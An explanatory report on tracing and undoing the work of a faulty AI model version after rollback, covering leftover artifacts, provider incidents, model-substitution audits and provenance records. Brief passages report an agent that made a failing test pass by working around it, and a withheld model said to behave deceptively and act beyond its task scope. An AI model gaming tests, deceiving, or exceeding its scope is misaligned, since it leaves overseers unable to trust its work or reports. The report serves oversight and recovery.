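# Undoing the work of a faulty AI model: code, documents and infrastructure that remain after rollback

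## What agents leave behind and why switching back the model does not remove it

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, which include reading files, running commands, calling other software and checking the results. The model version and the harness determine how the agent behaves. A model version is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces. The harness is the software around the model, which supplies its standing instructions, tools, memory and settings. Companies sell models under product names and can change the version behind a name without changing the name.

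A model version can prove faulty after it goes into use. For example, it might skip a security check more often than its predecessor did, or handle one kind of request wrongly, without anyone noticing for two weeks. The operator's first response is usually a model rollback, which points its systems at an earlier version so that new requests go to the old weights within minutes. The code, settings and documents that the faulty version wrote during those two weeks remain. Here, an artifact is anything an agent writes that outlasts its session, and a recall is the whole effort to find and undo the effects of a faulty model version inside an organization.

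### Where the effects sit

An agent's effects can be in the model's weights, in the agent's own memory and settings, or in external repositories, servers and documents. Rolling back the model restores only the weights.

The model's weights are simple to restore. An agent normally uses them without changing them, so an earlier version comes back exactly as it was. But if an organization has trained its own model on the faulty agent's output, that second model also carries the effects, and switching back the first does not remove them.

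An agent's memory is harder to undo when it persists between sessions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a theory of how agents can absorb changed instructions in the middle of a task, distinguishes an agent's context (its beliefs and the information it has gathered) from the changes it has made to the world. Within a single session, the operator can always cut the context off at an earlier point, because it is only data. But many agents now keep state from one session to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts as persistent state not only remembered facts but also lists of open tasks, permissions, stored credentials and rules for when to act unprompted. Any of these can affect a later session. An agent can reuse a procedure it learned from one successful job in a situation where it does not fit, and a summary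 from months ago can override fresh evidence because the memory search ranks it higher.

All of this remains after the weights are switched back, and the restored model reads it. A sound model can repeat a faulty model's mistakes if it has the faulty model's notes in its context. Tools for repairing such state are scarce. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or recovering it. They call rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of a stored item.

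Zhai and colleagues treat an agent's effects on the outside world as only partly recoverable. An agent can delete a file it created, but it can only send a correction after a wrong email, and it cannot take back a settled payment. Switching back to an earlier model does not change which of these effects can be undone.

Coding agents come with an undo function, but it covers less than a user might expect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes a snapshot of the code before each user prompt and can return to it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the snapshots cover only edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools. The undo function does not reverse file changes made by shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), most edits by subagents (helper agents that handle parts of a job), or, normally, edits from other sessions running at the same time. By default,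 Claude Code deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after it last saved one. Anthropic describes the function as a quick recovery within a session and advises users to keep their permanent history in a version control system.

### One task and what survives it

Software teams keep their code in a repository, where a version control system such as Git records the history of the files. A commit is one recorded set of changes, with an author, a date and a message. A branch is a separate line of commits where someone can work without affecting the main line. When the work is ready, its author opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main line. Colleagues then comment on it, ask for changes or approve it. Opening a pull request usually starts an automated build and test, in which a server builds the program, runs the team's tests and reports any failures.

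Two kinds of file in a repository are especially important here. A configuration file holds settings that the program reads when it starts or runs, such as time limits and the addresses of other servers, so editing it changes the program's behavior without changing the code. An instruction file holds guidance for agents in ordinary language, such as the project's conventions, the commands to use and things to avoid, and the harness loads it into the model's context.

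Suppose an online shop gets complaints that payments fail whenever the card processor is slow, and someone assigns the ticket to an agent. The agent edits the payment code to resend the charge when the processor doesn't respond, and writes a test that checks for the second attempt. It raises the number of permitted retries from zero to three in a configuration file. It updates the support manual to advise customers to wait because the system will retry automatically. It also adds a line to the instruction file saying that calls to outside services should retry three times. The agent opens a pull request, the tests pass, a colleague approves, and the change goes live that afternoon.

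The code never checks whether the first charge went through. If the processor was slow but did its work, the customer pays twice. Say that slips of this sort are typical of the model version, and that the shop switches back to the previous one a fortnight later. This is what remains:

| What remains | Where it sits | Its effect from then on |
|---|---|---|
| The code change | The main line of the repository, and copies on developers' machines | Runs when a payment stalls; other code may call it or copy it |
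| The test | The repository | Passes while the fault is there, and fails if someone takes the retry out |
| The retry limit | A configuration file and the running servers | Applies to every part of the program that reads the same setting |
| The built program | A package store and the servers | Runs until someone deploys a new build |
| The manual page | The documentation site, plus any printed or emailed copies | Support staff repeat it to customers |
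| The line in the instruction file | The repository | Enters the context of later agents, whatever their model version |
| The pull request text and the reply on the ticket | The code host and the ticket system | Colleagues and agents take it as the reason the code is as it is |
| A script the agent wrote to imitate a slow processor | The repository or somebody's disk | Colleagues may use it to test other things |
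| The agent's saved notes | The harness's memory store | Come up again in later sessions about payments |
| The double charges | The shop's database and the customers' bank accounts | Stand until someone refunds them |

Switching back the model changes none of the items in these rows. Git holds the history of some of them, so an engineer can at least see what the code and the retry limit were before. Git does not track the emailed copies of the manual or the customers' bank accounts.

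The line in the instruction file is especially awkward because it is stored in the repository but works as a setting for the agent. A week after the switch, an agent running the good version may load that line and add three retries to the code that books deliveries, making a new commit with a mistake that came from the bad version. That commit is derived work, meaning work that copied, called, read or relied on an affected artifact. People produce derived work as readily as agents do.

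### How much agents write

One task of this sort takes an afternoon to repair. The difficulty is the number of them, which grew very fast during 2026. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, takes the figures from *Octoverse* (2026), the annual report of GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March, and GitHub considers the count a minimum because it includes only the agents GitHub can detect. About 87% of the agents' pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

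At that rate, agents open around 3.7 million pull requests a day. A model version handling a tenth of that traffic would open about 2.6 million in a week, though teams would not merge all of them.

The share is higher still inside the companies that build the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but line counts are a reasonable measure for a recall, since someone has to go through the lines whether or not they were useful. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from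 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

Ordinary firms are probably well below that. In early 2026, DX, a company that tracks how organizations use AI, asked developers at more than 500 organizations how much of their merged code AI had written, and the answers averaged roughly 30% (*AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*). The developers were guessing about their own work, and they answered before the jump in GitHub's numbers between March and September.

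Counts that rely on open declarations are far lower. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the open-source packages that other software depends on most, and finds a declared AI contribution in 5.32% of commits in July 2026, up from 0.48% in August 2025. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) found recognizable agent signatures on about 6% of recent commits in 1,226 established projects. They treat that as a lower bound because developers can switch the signatures off or delete them. Some of the gap between 6% and 40% arises because one study counts commits in old, carefully kept projects, while the other counts pull requests across a whole platform full of new ones. Some of it may well be unlabeled agent work, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

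Agents also do more on a single instruction than they did a year or two ago. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organization that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines this as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic puts the horizon at about four minutes for its best model of March 2024, about an hour and a half for its best model a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

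These numbers measure how long the work would take a person, though people often read them as the time an agent runs unattended. The agent may finish much sooner. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude took about two hours to trace a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, where a person would have needed two to three days. Runs can also be long. A team of agents that Anthropic set to work on an open research problem used 800 hours in total and designed every experiment themselves. For a recall, the human-time figure is arguably more useful than the running time, because it is closer to the amount of work that one instruction starts. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a single class of errors at Anthropic, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

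An organization also cannot count on its staff to remember what the agents did. In an analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The engineer who assigned the payment ticket would remember asking for a fix, but probably not the line in the instruction file.

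The people who would have to check a faulty model's past work are already busy reviewing new changes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and then agents. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Code review became the bottleneck, so part of the productivity gain never reached the firms' output. The volume of changes also strains version control systems. At Anthropic, merges per day grew more than tenfold, source control became the biggest bottleneck in development, and the company moved to a system of its own within five months.

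After a large organization switches back from a faulty model version, its engineers still have to find everything that version's agents wrote, along with whatever people and other agents have since built on it. They then have to remove or repair the faulty parts without breaking the rest, and decide when to stop looking. Can they do this, and how much reviewer time would it take, how much software would it break, and how much good work would be thrown away? How much would it help if the organization had kept a provenance record for each artifact, listing the agent, model version, instructions, time and reviewer behind it?

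## Establishing which version was faulty, when, and in what way

Someone has to define the fault before anyone can search for the faulty model's work, and "the new model is worse" is too vague to guide a search. A usable definition for the shop would be that one model version, in one harness, between two dates, wrote code that resends a charge without checking whether the first one went through. The fault window is the period, and the share of traffic, in which the faulty version or setting was producing work. Bad code will stay in service if the shop defines the fault too narrowly, and reviewers will spend weeks on sound code if the definition is too wide.

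### Three faults under unchanged model names

For about six weeks in spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its work had got worse. The problems varied widely depending on when they used it and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork (an agent for office work). The models' weights stayed the same, and the changes did not affect the API, which other companies' programs use to send requests directly to a model.

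| Change | In effect | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort as the default, instead of high | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that kept the default |
| A caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those that users resumed after more than an hour |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those that ran with the new system prompt |

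Reasoning effort controls how long a model thinks before it answers or acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests suggested that medium effort would greatly reduce waiting and only slightly reduce intelligence, so the company made medium the default. The program displayed notices that users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff. It's debatable whether work done at medium effort is faulty, since the model was sound and just thought less, and much of the work is probably fine.

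The caching bug is a clearer case. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the program cleared it at every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current turn disappeared. The agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Version 2.1.101 fixed the bug, so a computer that hadn't updated by April 10 presumably kept it for longer.

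The instruction to write less was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had released the line on April 16, the same day as Opus 4.7, so a team comparing its output before and after that date could easily have blamed the new weights.

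Anthropic took a long time to establish all this. It began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't tell them from the normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The caching bug had passed human review, automated code review and several layers of testing. Two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers, who needed more than a week to find the cause. Afterwards they had two models review the pull requests that had introduced it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the repositories it needed for full context, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a later model may find faults in old code that an earlier one missed, though the evidence is a single bug, and the engineers already knew which changes to have the models review.

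Suppose a company had written "Opus 4.6" on every commit that model made that spring. The label would cover sound work from before March 4, work done at reduced effort, work from sessions that had lost their reasoning, sound work from between April 10 and 16, and work done under the length limits. It would also cover work by agents that called the API directly, which none of the changes affected. A search for the label would miss everything Sonnet 4.6 wrote under the same faults. To identify the affected work, the company would have needed the Claude Code version, the effort setting, the system prompt and the timing of turns within each session, as well as the model version and the date.

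### Faults that hit some requests and spare others

Anthropic's problems the previous year were even harder for customers to trace, because identical requests could be handled differently. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the company's serving infrastructure that degraded Claude's output in August and early September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31. A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on August 25–28 and from Sonnet 4 between August 25 and September 2. A compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

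A fault in 16% of requests can affect more than 16% of tasks, because an agent makes many requests per task. If each request independently had a 16% chance of being faulty, a task of 20 requests in that hour had a 97% chance of including at least one faulty request (1 − 0.84²⁰). If the error kept hitting the same users, it affected fewer tasks but did more harm to each.

The list of known bugs and affected models also grew as Anthropic learned more. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a running incident notice, listed two bugs, which affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. The company added Opus 3 three days later. Its postmortem of September 17 covered three bugs and listed Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 among the affected models. A customer who relied on the September 9 list to decide which work to check would have left out everything produced by Opus models, although Anthropic was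 by then investigating complaints about Opus 4.1.

The programmer Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company on why it was slow to find the bugs. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations. A full recall would therefore have needed both the provider, which could work out which servers had misbehaved, and its customers, who held the resulting code and documents.

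### What a model name leaves open

Even the model version is often uncertain, because many developers choose a model by an alias, a short name that points to whichever version the provider currently recommends. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the alias "sonnet" in Claude Code means Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own API, Sonnet 4.6 on its platform on Amazon's cloud, and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock, another service that sells access to models. Two colleagues with the same setting can therefore be using different versions at the same time if they access the model through different services.

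An alias can also point to different versions over time. For its 2025 models, Anthropic typically moved an alias to a new version within a week of release, according to its *Models overview*. For work from such a week, an alias and a date are not enough to identify the version that produced it.

Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights and configuration behind a full model ID never change. But the request router, the safety classifiers that screen requests, and the sampling logic that picks each word from the model's probabilities can change while the ID stays the same. If a model starts to behave differently under the same ID, Anthropic considers an update to one of these components the most likely cause.

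A single session can also involve several versions. One mode of Claude Code plans with Opus and then writes with Sonnet. When safety classifiers flag a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models, Claude Code automatically switches to another model. A resumed session usually keeps its old model, but on Bedrock and some other services it uses the model in the current settings. Anthropic directs users who run Claude Code from scripts to the modelUsage output field, which gives the model actually used. This is better to store than the name of the requested model.

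OpenAI also reroutes some users of its coding agent after cybersecurity checks, according to guidance that a user quotes in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. OpenAI was still planning to add notices telling users they had been rerouted, according to the same guidance.

A provider may also serve a different model from the one it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, whether deliberate or accidental: a smaller model of the same family, a compressed copy with less precise weights, a model from another family, or a retrained variant. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of access to well-known models and found 17 of them in use in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) at three of these resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check, which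 compares a model's answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

The researchers caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that passing once does not show that later requests go to the same model. These resellers also get around regional restrictions, so their failure rate is weak evidence about firms that buy directly from a developer.

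### Testing which model answered

A provider that swaps the model for only a few requests is harder to catch. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test for this that needs nothing from the provider except the text it returns. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and computes how improbable each response is under it. The score for one response is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

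where sₜ is the surprisal of token t (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that word or word fragment), Hₜ is the surprisal expected at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. A typical response from the advertised model scores near zero.

Honest providers run the same model with different settings, which tends to shift all the scores in a batch together. So the test finds the temperature, a setting for how random the output is, at which the batch's average score is closest to zero. It then counts the responses that still score above 3. In the experiments, an endpoint failed if more than five to eight of 200 responses scored this high, depending on the set-up.

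When one request in ten went to a substitute model, an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution 99% of the time in the median case. The audit raised false alarms no more than 7% of the time on any of 26 honest endpoints that followed the requested temperature, did not heavily compress the weights and documented no system prompt of their own. An earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected no substitution at that rate after Mei and colleagues adapted it to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

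The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect, yet a recall would most often require telling consecutive releases apart. When an outside provider used the previous release for a tenth of requests, the test detected it 33% of the time on short answers and 69% on longer ones. On the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected it on longer answers, even when the previous release handled a quarter of requests.

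The test also requires the model's weights, so a customer of a closed model such as Claude cannot run it. It compares batches of outputs, so it can't show which model produced a single commit. An endpoint that served the advertised model but added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on longer ones, so a change in the harness can produce the same test result as a change of model.

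### Sorting faults by how to search for them

Once an organization knows roughly what ran and when, the nature of the fault determines how it can look for the affected work.

A general loss of quality can't be identified from any one artifact. Suppose a team's agents normally fail 100 tasks in 1,000, and a 3% drop means three more failures in every hundred tasks. The agents now fail 130, and nothing in the code distinguishes the extra 30 failures from the 100 that would have happened anyway. Engineers can choose what to review only by the fault window and the settings, so most of what they review will be sound.

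A repeated, recognizable flaw is much easier to find, because engineers can search for the flaw itself, whoever wrote it. Static analysis tools, which check code for known patterns without running it, can search a whole repository. How much this helps depends on whether a model repeats its flaws across projects.

*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that models often repeat the same security flaws. The researchers had six models write web applications of five types, such as online shops and dashboards, and ran two static analysis tools on the code. For each model, they built a table linking each visible feature, such as a login form or a checkout, to the flaws that appeared more often with that feature than elsewhere. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, tended to produce login code with insecure random numbers.

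The tables used only the visible features of new applications, and in 69% of cases they predicted at least one flaw that the first scanner later found, compared with 10% for the same number of random guesses. About 20 sample projects were enough to build a good table. An organization could build a similar table for a faulty version if it still had access to that version.

However, the flaws did not recur reliably. The score for whether a flaw persisted when the researchers reworded the same request ranged from 12% to 36%, depending on the model. Even for the best model, only 54% of the predicted flaws were present. Reviewers can therefore use such a table to decide where to look first, but not to rule out flaws in the rest of the code.

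It is also hard to tell from such flaws which model wrote the code. When Kordonsky and colleagues deliberately used the wrong model's table, they still found about three-quarters as many of the flaws as with the right one. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) go further and argue that the risk depends on the task and not on the model. They had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each write three office scripts from the same prompts. Of 17 classes of vulnerability, nine appeared in scripts from all three assistants and 14 in scripts from at least two.

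That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the study covers only nine scripts and the AI reviewer was told to list at most five problems in each. It listed 45 in all, the maximum for every script, so the counts could not have shown one model to be worse than another. The two studies are also compatible, since models may make the same mistakes but at different rates. Neither study compares a version with its direct predecessor. To make that comparison for a recall, the organization would have to run both versions on the same tasks and count how often the flaw appears in each.

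Tests written to pass rather than to check the code are a different kind of fault, because engineers would normally use tests to find the other faults. The shop's new test passes as long as the double-charging code is in place. In the *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* thread, a user describes a milder case, in which a leftover record in a test database was making tests fail. Instead of removing the record, the agent added code to generate random names and emails. This anecdote doesn't show how common the problem is. Engineers can look for commits that changed a failing test along with the code it covers, or break the code on purpose and see whether the test still passes.

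The hardest faults to find would be flaws that a model wrote to escape review. A recent case raises this concern but does not establish that a model has written such flaws. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News) reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites The New York Times for the decision.

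Those are reasons for withholding a model, not findings of hidden flaws in code. But withholding a model, like rolling one back, affects only future work. If a company had already let such an agent work on its systems, the company would still have to find out what the agent had done. It could not rely much on past approvals, or on the agent's own commit messages and pull request text. It would have to start from everything the agent had access to, including systems outside its assigned tasks.

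## Recording which model wrote what

Once the shop knows which version and settings were at fault, it needs the answer to one query: everything that version wrote between two dates. Suppose the faulty version was model-x and it ran from September 1 to September 14. If the shop kept its provenance records in a database table, an engineer could write the query like this:

```
SELECT artifact, location
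FROM provenance
WHERE model_used = 'model-x'
  AND written_at >= '2026-09-01'
  AND written_at <  '2026-09-15';
```

For a fault like Claude Code's caching bug, the engineer would add conditions on the harness version and the session. A team without such a table has to work out the answer from whatever its tools recorded, which might be a line in a commit message, an account name, a note about individual lines of code, a log of the agent's session or a signed statement.

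Routine changes to a Git history break some of these records. Developers squash commits (combine several into one), rebase them (re-create them on top of newer work) and copy single commits to other branches. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long number computed from the commit's files, message, names and dates. All three operations produce new commits with new hashes, so a record that refers to the old hash no longer leads to the code in use.

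### Commit trailers

A trailer is a structured line at the end of a commit message. The shop's payment fix might have had this message:

```
Resend card charge when the processor times out

Fixes ticket 4127.

Assisted-by: shop-agent:model-x
Reviewed-by: H. Brandt
```

Either the harness adds the trailer or the developer types it. It needs no special tools, and everyone who copies the repository gets it.

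A trailer normally survives a rebase, because Git keeps the commit message. A squash is more likely to lose it. The person combining the commits can edit the old messages and may delete all but one, or a hosting platform may instead build the new message from the title and description of the pull request. Even if the old text stays, Git recognizes trailers only in the last paragraph of a message, so a program that reads trailers can miss one in the middle. A plain text search would still find it.

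Trailers also apply to whole commits, so if a colleague rewrites half the agent's lines before committing, the trailer still marks every line in the commit as the agent's. If someone later pastes the agent's lines into another file, the new commit has no trailer unless that person adds one.

With trailers, the recall query becomes a search of the commit history:

```
git log --all --since="2026-09-01 00:00" --until="2026-09-15 00:00" \
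  --grep="^Assisted-by: .*model-x"
```

The date options in this command can miss commits because they use the committer date, which is when someone last re-created the commit, rather than the author date, which is when the author wrote the change. If the agent wrote a change on September 10 and a developer rebased it on September 20, a search that ends before September 20 misses it. It's safer to search all dates for the trailer and then filter by author date.

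### Separate accounts for agents

An organization can also give each agent its own account. Git already has fields for this:

```
Author:     shop-agent
AuthorDate: 2026-09-04 10:51
Commit:     H. Brandt
CommitDate: 2026-09-04 15:20
```

When an agent writes a change and a developer later rebases it, Git lists the agent as author and the developer as committer. Git takes both names from settings on the computer in use, so anyone can enter any name. The hosting platform separately records which account uploaded the commits or opened the pull request. That record is harder to fake because both actions require logging in.

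A rebase keeps each commit's recorded author. A squash records one author for the combined commit, who may be a person even if an agent wrote most of it. Git attributes pasted lines to whoever commits them.

The account identifies the agent but not the model version. The shop could work out the version from a separate record of when it switched shop-agent to model-x, as long as all the traffic switched at once. That method fails if an alias moved to a new version partway through the window or a router sent some requests to another model.

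### Notes about single lines

A finer record shows which lines came from an agent. Git can attach a note to a commit without changing the commit itself, and Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, uses such notes for line-level attribution. In simplified form, the note for the payment fix could look like this:

```
payments/charge.py
  s0193  41-58, 63
config/retry.yaml
  s0193  7
---
s0193: tool shop-agent, model model-x, person H. Brandt
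```

The upper part of the note lists the files and lines that came from session s0193, and the lower part lists the tool, the model and the person in charge. The harness reports each edit as the agent makes it, and the extension writes the note when someone commits. If a developer changes line 41 by hand before committing, the extension can credit that line to the developer. This is more exact than a trailer, although someone running a recall might want to know that the idea behind line 41 was the agent's.

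Notes are easier to lose than trailers. Git attaches them by commit hash, and by default it doesn't upload them with a developer's commits or carry them over when someone rebases. The organization has to turn on both behaviors or use an extension that does. When the hosting platform squashes commits on its servers, the developer's extension isn't running there, so the organization needs another program on the platform to rebuild the note. Without one, the main branch may have no notes, even if the notes on the deleted branches were perfect.

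If the notes survive, the query can work for code, but not for the reply on the ticket or the emailed copies of the manual, because Git never stored those.

### Session logs

A session log records what the agent did, step by step, whether or not the result went into Git. One entry might contain:

```
time             2026-09-04 10:42:07
session          s0193
harness          shop-agent 2.4.1
effort           medium
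model requested  fast
model used       model-x
action           edit file
target           config/retry.yaml, line 7
```

The harness or a gateway (a server that handles all the company's requests to models) writes the log. Separate fields for the requested model and the model used account for aliases and rerouting, at least where the provider reports which model it actually used. The harness version and effort setting matter for faults like Anthropic's in spring 2026.

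The log is the only one of these records that can routinely cover shell commands, emails, database changes and refunds. Squashing and rebasing don't alter the log, but they break its connection to the code, since any commit hash in it may refer to a commit that no longer exists on the main line. An engineer would then have to match the text of the logged edits with the current files, which gets harder as people change those files.

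Logs also expire. Claude Code, for example, keeps snapshots for about 30 days by default, but Anthropic needed more than a month to trace the first of its spring faults. Full logs are bulky and contain any customer names, passwords or private documents the agent read.

A trailer in the commit message containing only the session number would easily link each commit to the log. The number would survive a rebase, and the log would supply the model's version and settings.

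### Signed attestations

An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement about how an artifact was made. The TODO Group, a network of people who run companies' open-source programs, describes how existing tools could be used for agents' work. SLSA and in-toto are specifications for describing how software was built, and Sigstore is a system for signing those descriptions. The group also discusses an AI bill of materials, which would add the model or agent, its instructions, the level of human review and who was responsible. The scope and name of such a record are still undecided.

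For the payment code, the content could be:

```
subject       payments/charge.py, hash 9c1e...
agent         shop-agent 2.4.1
model         model-x
instructions  AGENTS.md, hash 47d0...
session       s0193
checks        212 tests passed
approved by   H. Brandt
signed by     shop build server, 2026-09-04 11:03
```

An experimental open-source project, OpenFab, works roughly this way. It takes a request in ordinary language, writes a specification with checks that a machine can run, produces the code and runs the checks. If the checks pass, it generates a signed attestation. It can also require several people to approve a change, which makes the review part of the evidence. The attestations travel with the repository, so someone can verify them after the code has moved to another hosting platform, or without a network connection.

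A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. If the build server copies "model-x" from the agent's settings while the provider is sending the request to another model, the server will sign a false statement and the signature will still be valid. Similarly, the signature on the approval can show that H. Brandt clicked the button, but not whether H. Brandt read the code. The signature does rule out someone quietly rewriting the record after the fault comes to light, which could matter in a dispute with a customer or insurer.

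After a rebase, an attestation that refers to the old commit's hash remains valid only for the old commit. An attestation that refers to the file's hash still applies if the file is unchanged. Even a single manual edit breaks the match, but the engineer can at least see that the file has changed since the attestation was signed.

| Record | After a squash or rebase | After copying or editing by hand | Can it answer the query? |
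|---|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | Usually survives a rebase; a squash may delete it | Pasted lines lose it; edited lines keep it | Only if it includes the version |
| Agent account | A rebase keeps the author; a squash leaves only one | Pasted lines get a new author | Only with a record of which version ran when |
| Line-level note | Comes loose unless a tool moves it | Credit can pass to the person line by line | Yes, for code in Git |
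| Session log | Stays intact, but its commit hashes go out of date | Keeps the original text for comparison | Yes, until the organization deletes the log |
| Signed attestation | Covers the new commit only if it refers to unchanged files | The hash no longer matches | Yes, if it includes the version and the organization can search it |

The TODO Group points out that nobody can check a record of which model wrote what by running the agent again, because the same prompt may produce different output. An engineer who doubts a build record can often rebuild the program and compare, but repeating an agent's task won't reveal which model version did it if no one recorded the version at the time.

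### How many commits have a label

To measure how complete the labels are, one needs the true number of AI-written commits, which is usually unknown. An exception is the mathematics project described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), in which agents translated a long proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Agents generated all 126,367 lines of the finished library, but only 788 of the repository's 2,778 commits (28.4%) had a label marking them as AI-generated.

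A search for labels would therefore have missed 1,990 commits, more than two for each one it found. The team had no reason to hide the agents' work, since the project was meant to have agents write the proof. The labels are probably missing because some tools added them and others didn't. If so, a recall could find nearly all the work from one harness and almost none from another, and the average of 28.4% would be little help in estimating how much of the faulty version's work the engineers had found.

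Knowing that agents wrote everything doesn't help much either, because work on such projects can pass between different models, harnesses and people, according to Lu and colleagues. Someone looking for one model version's proofs would still have to sort the 1,990 unlabeled commits by other means. A faulty model would do limited damage here because Lean checks each proof, whoever wrote it, but payment code has no such checker.

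Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code credited Copilot, the company's AI assistant, with commits that people had written on their own. Rudra (2026), in *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, traces this to a setting that adds a "Co-authored-by: Copilot" trailer:

| When | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March, version 1.110 | Off | No trailer unless the user asked for one |
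| April, after a change merged on April 16 | All | A trailer on any commit involving AI, even a short completion |
| Version 1.119 | Off | No trailer unless the user asks for one |

Microsoft made the April change without a release note. A fault in the detection also added the trailer to commits made without AI, including those by users who had disabled the editor's AI features. The editor added the line after the user had finished the message, so users had no chance to see and delete it. One developer threw away Copilot's suggested message, wrote a new one, and still found Copilot listed as co-author.

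Dmitriy Vasyura, the VS Code team member who approved the change, apologized on the forum Hacker News for turning the feature on without enough scrutiny. Vasyura wrote that there was no ill intent and that some customers expected the editor to label AI-generated code. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* quotes Vasyura admitting that the feature "should not be reporting changes that were not done by AI" and promising to fix it.

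Those trailers are still in the history of every project that received them, unless someone has rewritten that history. A company searching that spring's commits for Copilot's work will also find an unknown number that people wrote by hand. If its developers had signed their commits, the signatures would have covered the false trailers too. Even the accurate trailers are of limited use in a recall, because Copilot runs several models and the trailer doesn't record which one was used.

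### The Linux kernel's argument over Assisted-by

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have argued about model labels at greater length than anyone else, and for a few months their rules asked for almost exactly what a recall needs. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prescribed a trailer with the agent's name, the model version and any special analysis tools:

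```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

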